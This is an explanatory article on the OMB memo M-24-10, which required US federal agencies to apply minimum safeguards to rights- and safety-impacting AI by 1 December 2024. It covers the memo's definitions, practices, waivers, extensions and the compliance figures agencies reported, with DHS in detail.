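# The December 2024 deadline for rights- and safety-impacting AI in US federal agencies (OMB memo M-24-10)

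## What the memo told agencies to do by 1 December 2024

On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to US federal agencies, told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements, and from then on they were to stop using any such AI that did not meet them. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the rule in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo usually called M-24-10. OMB replaced it in April 2025.

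The rule is usually summarized as a requirement that agencies shut off noncompliant AI by 1 December. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) reported that agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming the public "or stop using them". *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says agencies must terminate noncompliant uses by 1 December, though its next sentence mentions exclusions and extensions. The White House fact sheet, *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), emphasized the safeguards. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the White House paired its line about ceasing to use a system with an exception for cases that agency leaders could justify. None of these versions is exactly wrong, but the short form omits which AI the rule covered and what agencies had to do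 to comply, which are the subjects of most of the memo's risk section.

### What OMB is, and what its memos can do

OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024) describes it as responsible for implementing the president's policies, and it also houses the government's regulatory review staff. An OMB memo directs how agencies run themselves, but it is not a statute or regulation and cannot impose duties on companies or citizens. A later director can withdraw it with another memo.

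The immediate reason for M-24-10 was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1(b) of the order gave OMB's director 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI (Federal Register, 2023), and the memo came out on the 150th day. The guidance had to contain "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect rights or safety, and to name specific uses that agencies should presume to have such effects.

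Two statutes lay behind the order, and both appear as notes to *Responsibility of Director*, a U.S. Code section on the OMB director's duties over information technology. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told the director to send every agency head a memo about AI within 270 days, by September 2021. The memo was to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers, and identify best practices for addressing discriminatory effects. The Act did not require it to order agencies to stop using any AI. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, goes further in one catch-all clause, which lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use and protection of government data and other information.

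One commenter on the draft memo doubted that OMB had the statutory authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responded to public comments and came out with the final memo, bases that authority on both Acts and on OMB's older power to set binding government-wide policy on information technology. This is OMB's reading of its own mandate, and it relies heavily on the catch-all clause.

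Other commenters wanted penalties, such as making budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to any penalty in advance, noting that the statutes and executive orders specified none, and pointed to its existing methods of oversight. OMB would therefore decide what pressure to put on an agency that missed the deadline.

Members of the public could not enforce the deadline either. Young wrote in a footnote that the memo covers only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or duties for anyone outside government. The executive order has a similar clause. A person who lost a benefit because of a system that lacked the safeguards could not sue under M-24-10, but could still invoke due process or anti-discrimination law, which the memo did not change.

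### The sentence that set the date

Section 5(a)(i) of M-24-10 required agencies to implement the minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 December 2024, "or else stop using any AI in their operations that is not compliant". This requirement was subject to the "details and caveats" in Section 5(c), which sets out the practices and several ways for an agency to keep using non-compliant AI after the deadline. These include an extension from OMB and a waiver from the agency's own Chief AI Officer (CAIO), the official responsible for carrying out the memo.

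Section 5(c) restated the deadline and required agencies to stop using noncompliant AI "until they achieve compliance", so a suspended system could return once the agency had done the work. The requirements applied to the AI functionality, not to the whole information system around it, so an agency that had to suspend a model for ranking claims could in principle go on processing claims. For AI already in use when the memo came out, Young left agencies to work out how to retire it safely without seriously disrupting essential government functions.

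*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023), the draft that OMB published for comment on 1 November 2023, set an earlier deadline of 1 August 2024. Like the final memo, it required agencies to comply by the deadline "or else stop using" the AI. Many commenters called August too aggressive, and some pointed out that OMB still had to issue separate rules on buying AI, due later in the year. OMB gave agencies about four more months.

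The final memo gave agencies four more months than the draft and narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI. The draft covered AI whose output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on an individual or a community. The final memo required the output to be "a principal basis" and the decision to concern a specific individual or entity. This change probably mattered more than the extra time, since it affected how many systems had to meet the deadline.

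### Which AI the rule covered

The memo takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defense statute and reads it broadly. It covers machine learning of any size and systems that work under constant human supervision. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which includes a lot of older government automation.

Within that field the minimum practices applied to two overlapping categories, which Young defined in Section 6. AI is rights-impacting if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and the decision has a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on one of the following:

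- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment;
- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them.

AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems), or strategic assets such as high-value property and classified information. This definition is looser than the one for rights-impacting AI because it requires only the potential for harm and covers AI that acts without anyone making a decision in between.

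Much depends on the phrase "principal basis", which the memo doesn't define. Agencies had to ask what role each output played in the decision. Young wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an output could share that role with other evidence. A human signature doesn't settle the question, because the memo's account of AI risk expressly includes systems that merely inform a human decision. If a caseworker approves nearly everything a model scores above some threshold, the score is plausibly still a principal basis for the approval. A model's output plausibly isn't one if it only sorts the files the caseworker reads. The same software's output could therefore be a principal basis in one job and not in another. OMB made a related point about testing, contrasting a text-summarization tool that condenses news articles with one that helps review applications for veterans'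 benefits.

To reduce the guesswork, Appendix I lists purposes for which OMB presumed that AI met one of the definitions. There are fourteen entries for safety and fourteen for rights, and one of them, on medical uses such as diagnosis and choice of treatment, appears word for word in both. The safety list includes AI that

- controls safety-critical functions in dams, electrical grids or nuclear reactors;
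- moves vehicles or workplace robots;
- detects weapons;
- decides whether to summon first responders;
- controls access to government buildings.

The list of rights-impacting uses includes facial recognition and crime forecasting in law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration and asylum cases, tenant screening, hiring and firing, choosing whom to audit, deciding eligibility for government benefits, and detecting benefits fraud. It also includes some less obvious uses, such as live translation without a competent interpreter present, when the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

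The lists were not meant to be complete, so a use that met a definition was covered even if it was unlisted. OMB rejected requests for an exhaustive list and for graded risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. It also rejected commenters' requests to ban some uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. Instead, it put crime forecasting and emotion detection on the presumed list, so agencies could use them if they followed the practices.

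A use matched a list if the AI served to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. This test was easier to meet than the one in the definitions, which required the AI to be a principal basis for the outcome, so a use could match a list but not the definition. If the CAIO found in writing that this was the case, the rule did not apply to that use.

### The minimum practices

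Safety-impacting AI had to meet nine practices. Rights-impacting AI had to meet the same nine and six more.

Agencies had to complete three of the nine practices before using an AI system or, for a system already in operation, before 1 December. The first was an AI impact assessment, which had to document the AI's purpose and expected benefit, with numbers where possible; its risks, including how it might fail and who would be most affected; and the quality and origin of its data. If a vendor would not hand over its data, the agency had to get a description detailed enough to cover these points. Young also wrote that agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

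The second was a test in conditions as close as possible to actual use. Laboratory accuracy was not enough, and an agency without access to a vendor's model had to test it another way, such as by querying the service and studying its outputs. The third was an independent evaluation of the assessment and test results, to check that the system worked as intended. The reviewer could be the agency's own CAIO, an internal oversight board or another agency office with testing duties, but not anyone who had been directly involved in developing the system.

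The other six practices had to be in place by the same date and continue for as long as the AI was in use. Agencies had to

- monitor the AI for declining performance, for changes in its effect on rights and safety, and for attacks specific to AI;
- have people review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification, repeating the real-world test each time;
- reduce new risks as they emerged, and stop using the AI as soon as practicable if the risk stayed above an acceptable level;
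- train the staff who operate it, including against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily;
- identify decisions that the AI may not make without additional human oversight, with a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough;
- describe the AI in plain language in the agency's inventory, its yearly public list of AI use cases, and give reasonable notice to people who deal with a service that relies on it and are likely to feel its effects.

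Agencies had to take two further steps before using rights-impacting AI. One was to test it for discrimination. The agency had to record whether the data contained information about protected characteristics such as race or age, and assess whether the model could use other attributes as proxies for them. It then had to measure whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups in real-world conditions, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions, so far as the law allowed.

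The other step was to consult affected communities, through usability tests, public hearings, customer surveys, outreach to unions or similar means. An agency had to use the feedback in its decisions, but negative feedback did not oblige it to drop a system. If it concluded that the AI would do more harm than good, it was not to use the AI. In fraud and criminal cases, an agency could consult a representative group instead of the people under investigation.

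Agencies had four more duties for as long as they used the AI. They had to monitor it for discrimination, and notify people when it led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. They had to offer human review and a possible remedy to anyone who wanted to contest the outcome. They also had to let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative, unless the AI was used solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. The last two duties applied only "where practicable", which let agencies use their judgment even without a formal exemption.

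Several of these practices also required agencies to stop using a system under certain conditions, so agencies had to keep complying after the December deadline. An agency with complete documentation on 1 December could still have to withdraw a system the following spring if monitoring found a risk the agency could not reduce. Washington Technology's *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024) quotes Young calling the policy the first to require concrete safeguards from federal agencies when their AI could affect the public's rights or safety.

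### Who was outside the rule

The memo covered AI that agencies developed, used or bought, and AI that others ran on their behalf. It did not cover private companies' own use of AI, and it affected vendors only through their government customers, who might ask for documentation or test results. It also did not cover state and local governments, even when they ran federally funded programs. OMB declined to make the practices a condition of federal grants, though it encouraged agencies to consider them when setting award criteria. As Taylor (2024) highlighted, the memo excluded basic and applied research unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application within the agency.

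The memo had two national security exclusions. It did not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category for certain military, intelligence and classified systems, whichever agency ran them. The executive order had reserved those systems for a separate national security memorandum. Some commenters feared that agencies would apply this label too broadly to shield law enforcement or immigration tools, and OMB replied that federal law limits the grounds for applying it. The memo also exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and the December deadline for all their AI, although Young encouraged them to follow the practices anyway.

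M-24-10 did not require the Defense Department to list its AI uses individually, because the Advancing American AI Act excuses the Department from the inventory requirement. The Department still had to publish yearly totals, including how many of its uses affected rights or safety and how far those uses complied with the minimum practices. Much military AI would have been exempt as part of a national security system, and the intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, had their own exemption. The rest of the Department's AI had to meet the practices. In the table of actions at the end of the memo, the note exempting the Department is attached to the inventory requirement, while the line ordering agencies to stop using noncompliant AI exempts only the intelligence community.

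## Determinations, extensions, waivers and exclusions

An agency did not always have to stop using AI that fell short of the minimum practices on 1 December 2024. The agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) could determine that the use fell outside the memo's definitions, OMB could grant an extension of the deadline, or the CAIO could waive particular practices for that use. The memo also excluded AI that an agency used only for certain kinds of evaluation and testing.

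A determination freed an AI use from all the practices, while a waiver lifted only the practices it named. An extension moved the deadline but left all the practices in place.

| Route | Who decides | Test | How long | Reporting and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | Agency CAIO | A use on the presumed lists does not meet the definition of rights- or safety-impacting AI | No fixed end; yearly recertification | Report to OMB within 30 days; public summary with reasons |
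| Extension | OMB | The use "cannot feasibly" meet the practices by the deadline | Up to one year, no renewal | Request to OMB before 15 October 2024; public inventory shows whether the agency asked |
| Waiver | Agency CAIO | Meeting a practice would raise overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed end; yearly recertification | Report to OMB within 30 days; public summary with reasons |
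| Exclusion | Nobody; it applies automatically | The agency uses the AI solely to evaluate a possible purchase or to carry out the required tests | While that remains the only use | No separate report |

Summaries often conflate the routes, partly because of the memo's wording. In Appendix I, Young wrote that the presumption "can be waived", although that step is a determination, and a waiver itself requires a "written determination". The paragraph on opting out of AI cites Section 5(c)(ii) as the source of the waiver power, but that subsection is about extensions. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an article on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), at one point calls two of the department's extensions "compliance exemptions", although DHS still had to bring both tools into compliance if it kept using them.

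### Determinations

OMB presumed that the uses listed in Appendix I were rights- or safety-impacting, and determinations applied only to those uses. To rebut the presumption, the CAIO had to consult other relevant officials and document a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. CAIOs could not delegate the decision, but they could make one determination for a group of closely related systems with substantially identical risks.

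An unlisted use needed no determination. If the agency reviewed it and concluded that it met neither definition, the agency marked it as "neither" in its inventory and did not have to provide a separate explanation. The main effect of the lists was therefore to make agencies document and justify that conclusion for listed uses.

The CAIO had to report each determination to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, and reassess it if the system or its context changed significantly. By 1 December 2024, and every year after, the agency also had to certify that its determinations still held and publish a summary of each with the reasons. OMB's August reporting instructions, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), told agencies to publish only a list of their determinations, but a summary and justification for each waiver.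 The memo still required reasons for both, though an agency that followed only the instructions might have published a list of determinations without them.

### Extensions

An extension was the only route that needed a decision from outside the agency. Agencies had to apply almost seven weeks before the deadline. They had to explain in detail why the use could not comply in time, describe how they were reducing the risks in the meantime, and give a plan for adopting the full set of practices. The draft memo (OMB, 2023) would have allowed requests up to the deadline and required only that extensions be for a "limited and defined duration". The final version capped extensions at a year and ruled out renewals.

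Because extension requests closed in October 2024, extensions seem to have been useful only for AI that agencies were already using or about to use. The memo has no extension process for systems that agencies launched later, such as in mid-2025.

Agencies had to publish their reasons for determinations and waivers, but not for extensions. On the inventory form, they reported whether they had requested an extension, but not why. Just Security criticized DHS's inventory for this omission. Eric Hysen, the department's CAIO, gave a general reason in *AI at DHS* (2024), writing that the department needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring.

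### Waivers

A CAIO could waive one or more practices for a specific system after finding, based on a risk assessment, that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Lack of time was not in itself a ground for a waiver. The memo did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", or require agencies to do so. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, repeated OMB's two grounds in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) without adding criteria.

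Waivers had no end date. In the draft memo, OMB had let them run for as long as the agency used the AI, subject to reassessment after significant changes. Some commenters wanted time limits, and others wanted no waivers at all. OMB responded by adding the yearly certification and the public summaries. As with determinations, the CAIO had to decide personally and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The CAIO could also revoke a waiver at any time.

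A waiver did not affect duties under other laws. Some commenters feared that an agency could waive the requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and so escape notice requirements in other laws. OMB replied that the practices supplement existing legal requirements.

Young gave CAIOs two extra grounds for waiving the right to opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative. They could do so if the alternative would be less fair, for instance because it had a disparate impact on a protected class, or if offering it would impose "undue hardship" on the agency. Hardship looks easier to show than an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

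### Exclusions and softer wording

Agencies did not have to apply for the exclusions. An agency could skip the practices while it used AI solely to evaluate a product it might buy and was not otherwise using, or solely to carry out the practices themselves, as in a controlled test. The testing exclusion did not cover use in real-world conditions unless the same section of the memo specifically allowed it. The memo elsewhere encourages pilots and limited releases for the final stages of testing, so a small live trial might have qualified, but the text is unclear on this point.

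Some of the practices also gave agencies discretion. Agencies had to provide human review and opt-outs only "where practicable", and seek public feedback only "where appropriate". Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, distinguish this kind of guidance from strict requirements such as testing before use. An agency that relied on these qualifiers did not have to report a waiver to OMB or publish a waiver summary. But if it found appeals impracticable, it had to arrange some other form of human oversight.

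The footnote on retiring older AI without disrupting essential functions left another gap, because Young set no time limit. An agency could plausibly have cited it to phase out a system over some weeks. But the footnote concerns how to stop using AI, and it is hard to read as permission to keep using it. GSA planned to shut down a system with a termination order from its AI board and technology office, then cut off access and secure the data.

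### A worked example: flagging claims for fraud review

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that scores every claim for signs of fraud and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. Detecting fraud against government services is on the rights-impacting list, so the agency would have to start by presuming that the rule covers its model.

Whether the CAIO could make a determination depends on what happens after the model flags a claim. If a flag freezes payment, or if investigators reject nearly every flagged claim, the score is plausibly a principal basis for a decision about someone's benefits. The CAIO would have a better case if investigators examined every claim and the score only affected the order, with no real delay for claimants.

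Hysen made similar judgments at DHS. The department's border surveillance towers use AI to distinguish people from objects of a similar shape, and agents review every image alert before acting. Hysen determined that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights, but said this would change if the AI predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Hurricane Score to estimate whether a person released from detention will stop complying with monitoring. Hysen classed the score as rights-impacting, even though officers treat it as one factor among many. A fraud score also predicts a particular person's conduct, so it looks more like the Hurricane Score than the towers.

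If the rule did cover the fraud model, the agency might have had grounds for an extension, for example if the vendor would not describe its training data until the contract came up for renewal in March 2025. The agency could have applied to OMB with a plan for meeting each missing practice, but only before 15 October, so it would have been too late if it discovered the problem in November. While those practices were missing, it might have had a second investigator check every flag and kept paying claimants until that check was complete.

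A waiver would require different facts, such as a flood that brings a surge of emergency claims and a new kind of fraud, which the agency retrains the model to detect. The memo calls for a new real-world test after a significant modification. If waiting for the test would delay emergency payments by a month, the CAIO could plausibly waive the test as an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A shortage of staff to run the test would be a much weaker argument. Even with a waiver, the agency would still have to follow every other practice, including monitoring for discrimination.

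The agency could withhold the opt-out without a waiver as long as it used the model solely against fraud. If it also used the scores to decide which claims to pay first, it would lose that exception and would have to offer an opt-out where practicable, unless the CAIO waived the requirement.

An exclusion would apply if the agency were only trying out a rival product on closed claims before deciding whether to buy it. A second would apply if the agency ran its own model on closed claims to complete a missing test, even after taking the model out of live use. Neither would cover routine scoring of live claims.

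If flags froze payments, the agency had not finished testing for discrimination, nobody had requested an extension and no ground for a waiver applied, the agency would have had to stop using the model on 1 December. It could also have to stop after finishing the test, if the results showed a risk of unlawful discrimination that it could not adequately reduce. Investigators could still choose claims themselves or use fixed rules written by staff, which the memo does not count as AI.

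Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score had to comply before 1 December or be shut down. A departmental review found that it lacked sufficient testing for bias. DHS and ICE then compared its scores with who had actually absconded, across age, gender and nation of origin. They found no demographic bias, and Hysen's office concluded that the system met the requirements.

### Did the exceptions let agencies judge themselves?

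Civil liberties groups criticized the memo's waivers and exceptions. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, objected that agencies' decisions to waive or opt out of the required practices were "not subject to external review" and wanted OMB to scrutinize and challenge those decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement diluted the memo's broad scope. The Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) warned that agencies could "unilaterally grant themselves a waiver", though it welcomed the public justifications as an improvement on the draft.

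Amos Toh, senior counsel at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network that agencies should never be able to waive some practices. Even in an emergency, he argued, an agency could do a short impact assessment first and a fuller one later. Young's memo let CAIOs waive any of the practices. A waiver had to be based on its own risk assessment, but that assessment did not have to cover everything in an impact assessment, such as the quality of the training data.

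Friedler and Selbst give practical reasons for leaving so much to agencies. Friedler contributed to the memo while working at the White House. Agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, which Friedler and Selbst consider too many for OMB's single technical office to oversee. Agencies also have the relevant experts, such as health professionals who understand medical AI.

This is a good argument for letting agencies handle routine compliance, but a weaker one for letting them approve their own exceptions. There were far fewer exceptions than uses, and OMB was already deciding extension requests case by case. Friedler and Selbst also describe a Canadian process in which a questionnaire gives each AI system a risk score, and riskier systems need approval from more senior officials. The riskiest need approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. OMB could similarly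 have required its own approval for exceptions covering the most serious uses.

The conditions still constrained CAIOs, because a specific senior official had to answer for each decision and OMB could use the reports as evidence to object. Some agencies added internal checks. At DHS, lawyers and the privacy and civil rights offices reviewed classifications before Hysen made the final decision, and GSA required its AI board to approve waivers as well.

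But all of these reviewers worked for the agency that wanted to use the AI. Young also told CAIOs to promote AI, including by advocating its benefits to the public, so the official who ruled on exceptions had a stake in adoption. OMB received the reports after the decisions, and the memo did not require OMB to approve them or respond. Agencies could also withhold details from the public summaries where law or government policy required it, which probably mattered most in law enforcement.

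Determinations were probably a bigger weakness than waivers, because they removed all the practices at once and often depended on the undefined phrase "principal basis". Just Security argues that DHS applied the phrase too narrowly and often treated human review as enough to take a tool outside the rule, even though people tend to defer to automated outputs. The Hurricane Score decision suggests that DHS did not always treat human review as enough. Just Security also argues that the towers clearly affect rights, because their purpose is to start a process of locating and detaining people. Hysen, citing public interest, ordered that the towers meet the practices by 1 February 2025 anyway, but the memo allowed DHS to leave them exempt.

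## What agencies reported when the deadline passed

Agencies had to submit their 2024 AI inventories by 16 December, about two weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices. The next day, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), which combines the agencies' public lists, showed 1,757 AI uses at 37 agencies. The agencies had classified 227 of these as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. OMB had granted 206 extensions. There seems to be no documented case of an agency switching off a system for missing the deadline.

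### The government-wide figures

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 145 of the 227 covered uses, or about 64%, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). The vast majority of VA's uses were medical. VA runs the country's largest integrated health system, and OMB presumed that AI for diagnosis or choice of treatment was covered. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov that many of the department's AI uses were medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared.

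The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 271 AI uses, more than any other agency, but classified only four as covered. HHS treats far fewer patients itself than the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does, which probably explains much of the difference in their numbers of covered uses. The two departments may also have read the definitions differently. VA had written an internal document that classified a representative set of uses and gave reasons for each classification.

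The figure of 206 extensions comes from the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a page on the website of the government's technology chiefs. Agencies most often wanted more time to conduct independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete AI impact assessments. OMB considered three things when it reviewed the requests:

- the agency's reasons for missing the deadline;
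- what the agency was doing to comply, and to reduce the risks in the meantime;
- whether critical government processes might be interrupted if OMB refused and the AI had to go offline.

M-24-10 did not require extension requests to cover the third. It resembles one of the memo's grounds for a waiver, an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency with an essential system that did not meet the memo's requirements could therefore ask OMB for more time on much the same grounds, without waiving a requirement itself.

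Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* (2025) that OMB had granted the extensions "in select cases", and referred readers to the CIO website for details. "Select" is misleading, because 206 extensions is a very large number compared with the 227 AI uses that were subject to the practices. The extensions were equivalent to only about 12% of all the AI uses on the December list, but most of those uses were never subject to the practices.

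Martorana also reported that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for contesting the AI's output or opting out. If these percentages refer to the 227 uses, at most about 45 lacked an impact assessment and about 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Those numbers seem low given that there were 206 extensions and that these were two of the practices agencies most often needed time for. Agencies might have finished some of the work after requesting extensions in October, or needed extensions for other practices. Some extensions might have gone to uses that were not among the 227.

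### Did 91% of covered uses get extensions?

In *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an analysis written with the AI model Claude, Vota (2026) divides 206 by 227 and calls the result a "91 percent non-compliance rate". This mistake is easy to make because the CIO Council gave the two totals close together. The Council did not say that the 206 were a subset of the 227, but MeriTalk reported them that way.

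Figures from DHS show that at least eight of the 206 extensions must have gone to uses outside the December total of 227. Hysen reported 39 covered uses at the department and five extensions, which leaves 34 uses without one. If all 206 extensions had gone to uses in the December total, only 21 uses across the whole government would have lacked one. OMB's list counted 34 covered uses at DHS instead of 39, and neither OMB nor Hysen explained the difference. Even on OMB's count, at least 29 DHS uses had no extension, so at most 198 of the 227 could have had one.

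The Department of Justice was missing from the December list but appears in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), an updated version from 23 January.

| | 17 December 2024 | 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 37 | 41 |
| AI uses | 1,757 | 2,133 |
| Covered uses | 227 | 351 |
| Covered uses at VA | 145 | 145 |
| Covered uses at DHS | 34 | 34 |
| Covered uses at Justice | Not on the list | 124 |

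The four additional agencies were Justice, Education, Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration. Together they account for all 376 added uses, and Justice accounts for all 124 added covered uses.

Extension requests were due on 15 October, so OMB could have granted some to Justice well before Justice published its inventory. This is an inference, because the CIO Council did not break the extensions down by agency. The extra extensions might instead have gone to the Defense Department, which does not list its uses individually, or to uses that other agencies withheld from the public. Some agencies might also have received an extension and then reclassified or dropped the use before submitting their inventories.

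If 206 was the government-wide total, at most 59% of the 351 covered uses on the January list had extensions. The share could be lower, because some extensions may have gone to uses not on that list. OMB asked agencies on its reporting form whether they had requested an extension for each covered use, so counting the individual entries would measure the share better than dividing the totals.

An extension let an agency keep using AI legally while it completed the missing practices, so "non-compliance" is also the wrong term for it. Some covered uses did not need to comply by December because they were still in development. Vota's underlying concern is still reasonable, since agencies were using many systems that affect people's rights or safety without all the required safeguards.

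### The Department of Homeland Security

DHS explained its decisions in unusual detail. On 16 December it had 29 covered uses in operation and 10 not yet deployed. Hysen reported that 24 of the 29 met the minimum practices and that OMB had given the other five until 1 December 2025. He granted no waivers. The 10 remaining uses did not have to comply until DHS deployed them.

The figures for the deadline were slightly different. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) reports that the department had 40 covered uses on 1 December. Of the 28 in operation, 23 complied and five had extensions. Hysen said the figures changed because DHS retired one use before deploying it and identified another that was already deployed. If that second use had been new to the count, the two changes would have cancelled out and left the total at 40,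 so it was probably one that DHS had previously counted as not yet deployed.

DHS said it was in "full compliance" with the required practices. This is true in the sense that every deployed use either met them or had an extension, but a reader could wrongly conclude that all the safeguards were in place.

Fourteen of the 24 compliant uses involved face recognition or face capture. DHS had already approved these under a 2023 directive that requires testing and bars officials from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. Hysen's team reviewed the approvals again for M-24-10. The other 10 went through a new department-wide review. Having its own rules before the memo probably helped DHS meet the deadline.

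The five uses with extensions were

- CBP Translate, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use for informal conversations;
- Babel, which searches social media and other open sources for information about people who already interest CBP officers;
- Fivecast ONYX, which does similar work;
- the Passive Body Scanner, which helps find objects hidden on pedestrians at CBP facilities;
- the Video Analysis Tool, which picks out faces in video evidence so that investigators can compare them with federal databases.

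Hysen expected to bring all five into compliance well before the extensions ended. The wait for vendors' information suggests that getting an outside company to describe its product was sometimes the hardest part of complying.

The deadline's clearest effect at DHS was on the Hurricane Score, which the department kept using after adding the missing bias tests. DHS also kept the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain people after an immigration arrest. Hysen concluded that the practices did not apply to this tool because it only follows rules written by people and so did not count as AI.

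### Did any agency switch a system off?

Neither OMB, DHS, nor the critics who examined the inventories named a system that an agency shut down because it missed the deadline. The closest candidates are at DHS. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) reports that the department shut down a handful of AI programs by the end of 2024. They included Asylum Text Analytics, which tried to detect fraud in asylum claims, and a model that predicted approval of I-539 applications, which people file to extend or change a temporary immigration status.

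Shah, the executive director of Just Futures Law, a legal group that had campaigned against these tools, credits pressure from civil rights groups. The approaching deadline might have made DHS more willing to drop the programs, since it would otherwise have had to bring them into compliance, but Shah does not make that connection.

Other cases are weaker. The covered use that DHS retired after 1 December had never been deployed. Hysen planned to stop using Fivecast ONYX in 2025, but for budget reasons. According to Just Security, DHS shut down CBP One, a mobile app for asylum seekers, on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office. This was seven weeks after the deadline, and the app had not needed an extension.

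A "retired" entry in an inventory does not prove a shutdown. OMB told agencies to keep retired uses on their lists and mark them as no longer in use, so an entry could be years old. DHS listed one social media program, GOST, as retired in 2022. Other entries may describe systems that never operated. MeriTalk reports that VA retired 72 uses in its 2025 inventory because their "development and/or use" had ended, which could include projects VA abandoned before launch.

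Some systems listed as retired may still be running. Shah found that DHS had labeled some uses as retired after deciding that they weren't AI. Hysen acknowledged that earlier inventories had included technologies that weren't AI and ideas that DHS never carried out.

Showing that the deadline caused a shutdown would require evidence that an agency was using a system before December, that the system lacked a required practice, and that the agency stopped using it for that reason. An agency could have stopped using a system without announcing it, so the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that there were none. But OMB was willing to consider service interruptions when it reviewed extension requests, which made shutdowns of important systems less likely.

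### What critics found in the inventories

Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined agencies' answers about the 227 covered uses. For at least 25, agencies said they had no documentation of the data used to train and evaluate the AI, and for at least 105, they said they had no access to the source code. The real numbers could be higher, because agencies left the documentation question blank for 51 uses and the source code question blank for 60. Vendors alone had built more than half of the covered systems.

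Missing documentation is a more serious problem under M-24-10 than missing source code, because an agency could test a vendor's system without the code but couldn't complete an impact assessment with no information about the data. Some of the systems were still in development, and others had extensions. They include CBP's body scanner, one of the two agency scanning systems that Gizmodo found lacked data documentation.

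Varoon Mathur, who had coordinated the inventories at the White House, told Gizmodo that agencies could not understand the effects of their AI without the code, data or algorithm. Vendors argued that a scorecard describing a model's data and techniques should usually be enough, and that fuller disclosure could expose trade secrets. A good scorecard might satisfy the memo's requirement for a description of the data, but it would not replace a test in real conditions.

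The inventories also contained little detail about some systems that agencies considered compliant. Just Security found that CBP used the same paragraph for every covered use that had no extension. These uses made up a third of DHS's deployed covered uses. In the paragraph, CBP said that it had identified and mitigated the risks, and that details might be sensitive for law enforcement. The public therefore could not check whether CBP's safeguards worked. In its *AI Inventory*, last updated on 21 January 2025, the Department of Justice likewise promised to provide information on risk mitigation later.

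New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that DHS had left questions about adverse impacts, demographic disparities and appeals unanswered for 90% of its 198 AI uses. OMB required answers only for covered uses, which were about a fifth of the list, so the 90% figure overstates the problem. New America also found that none of the uses offered people a way to appeal or contest an AI-assisted decision. This is a stronger criticism, since human review was one of the minimum practices for rights-impacting AI. DHS might have relied on the qualifier "where practicable", but it seems unlikely that review was impracticable for every rights-impacting use.

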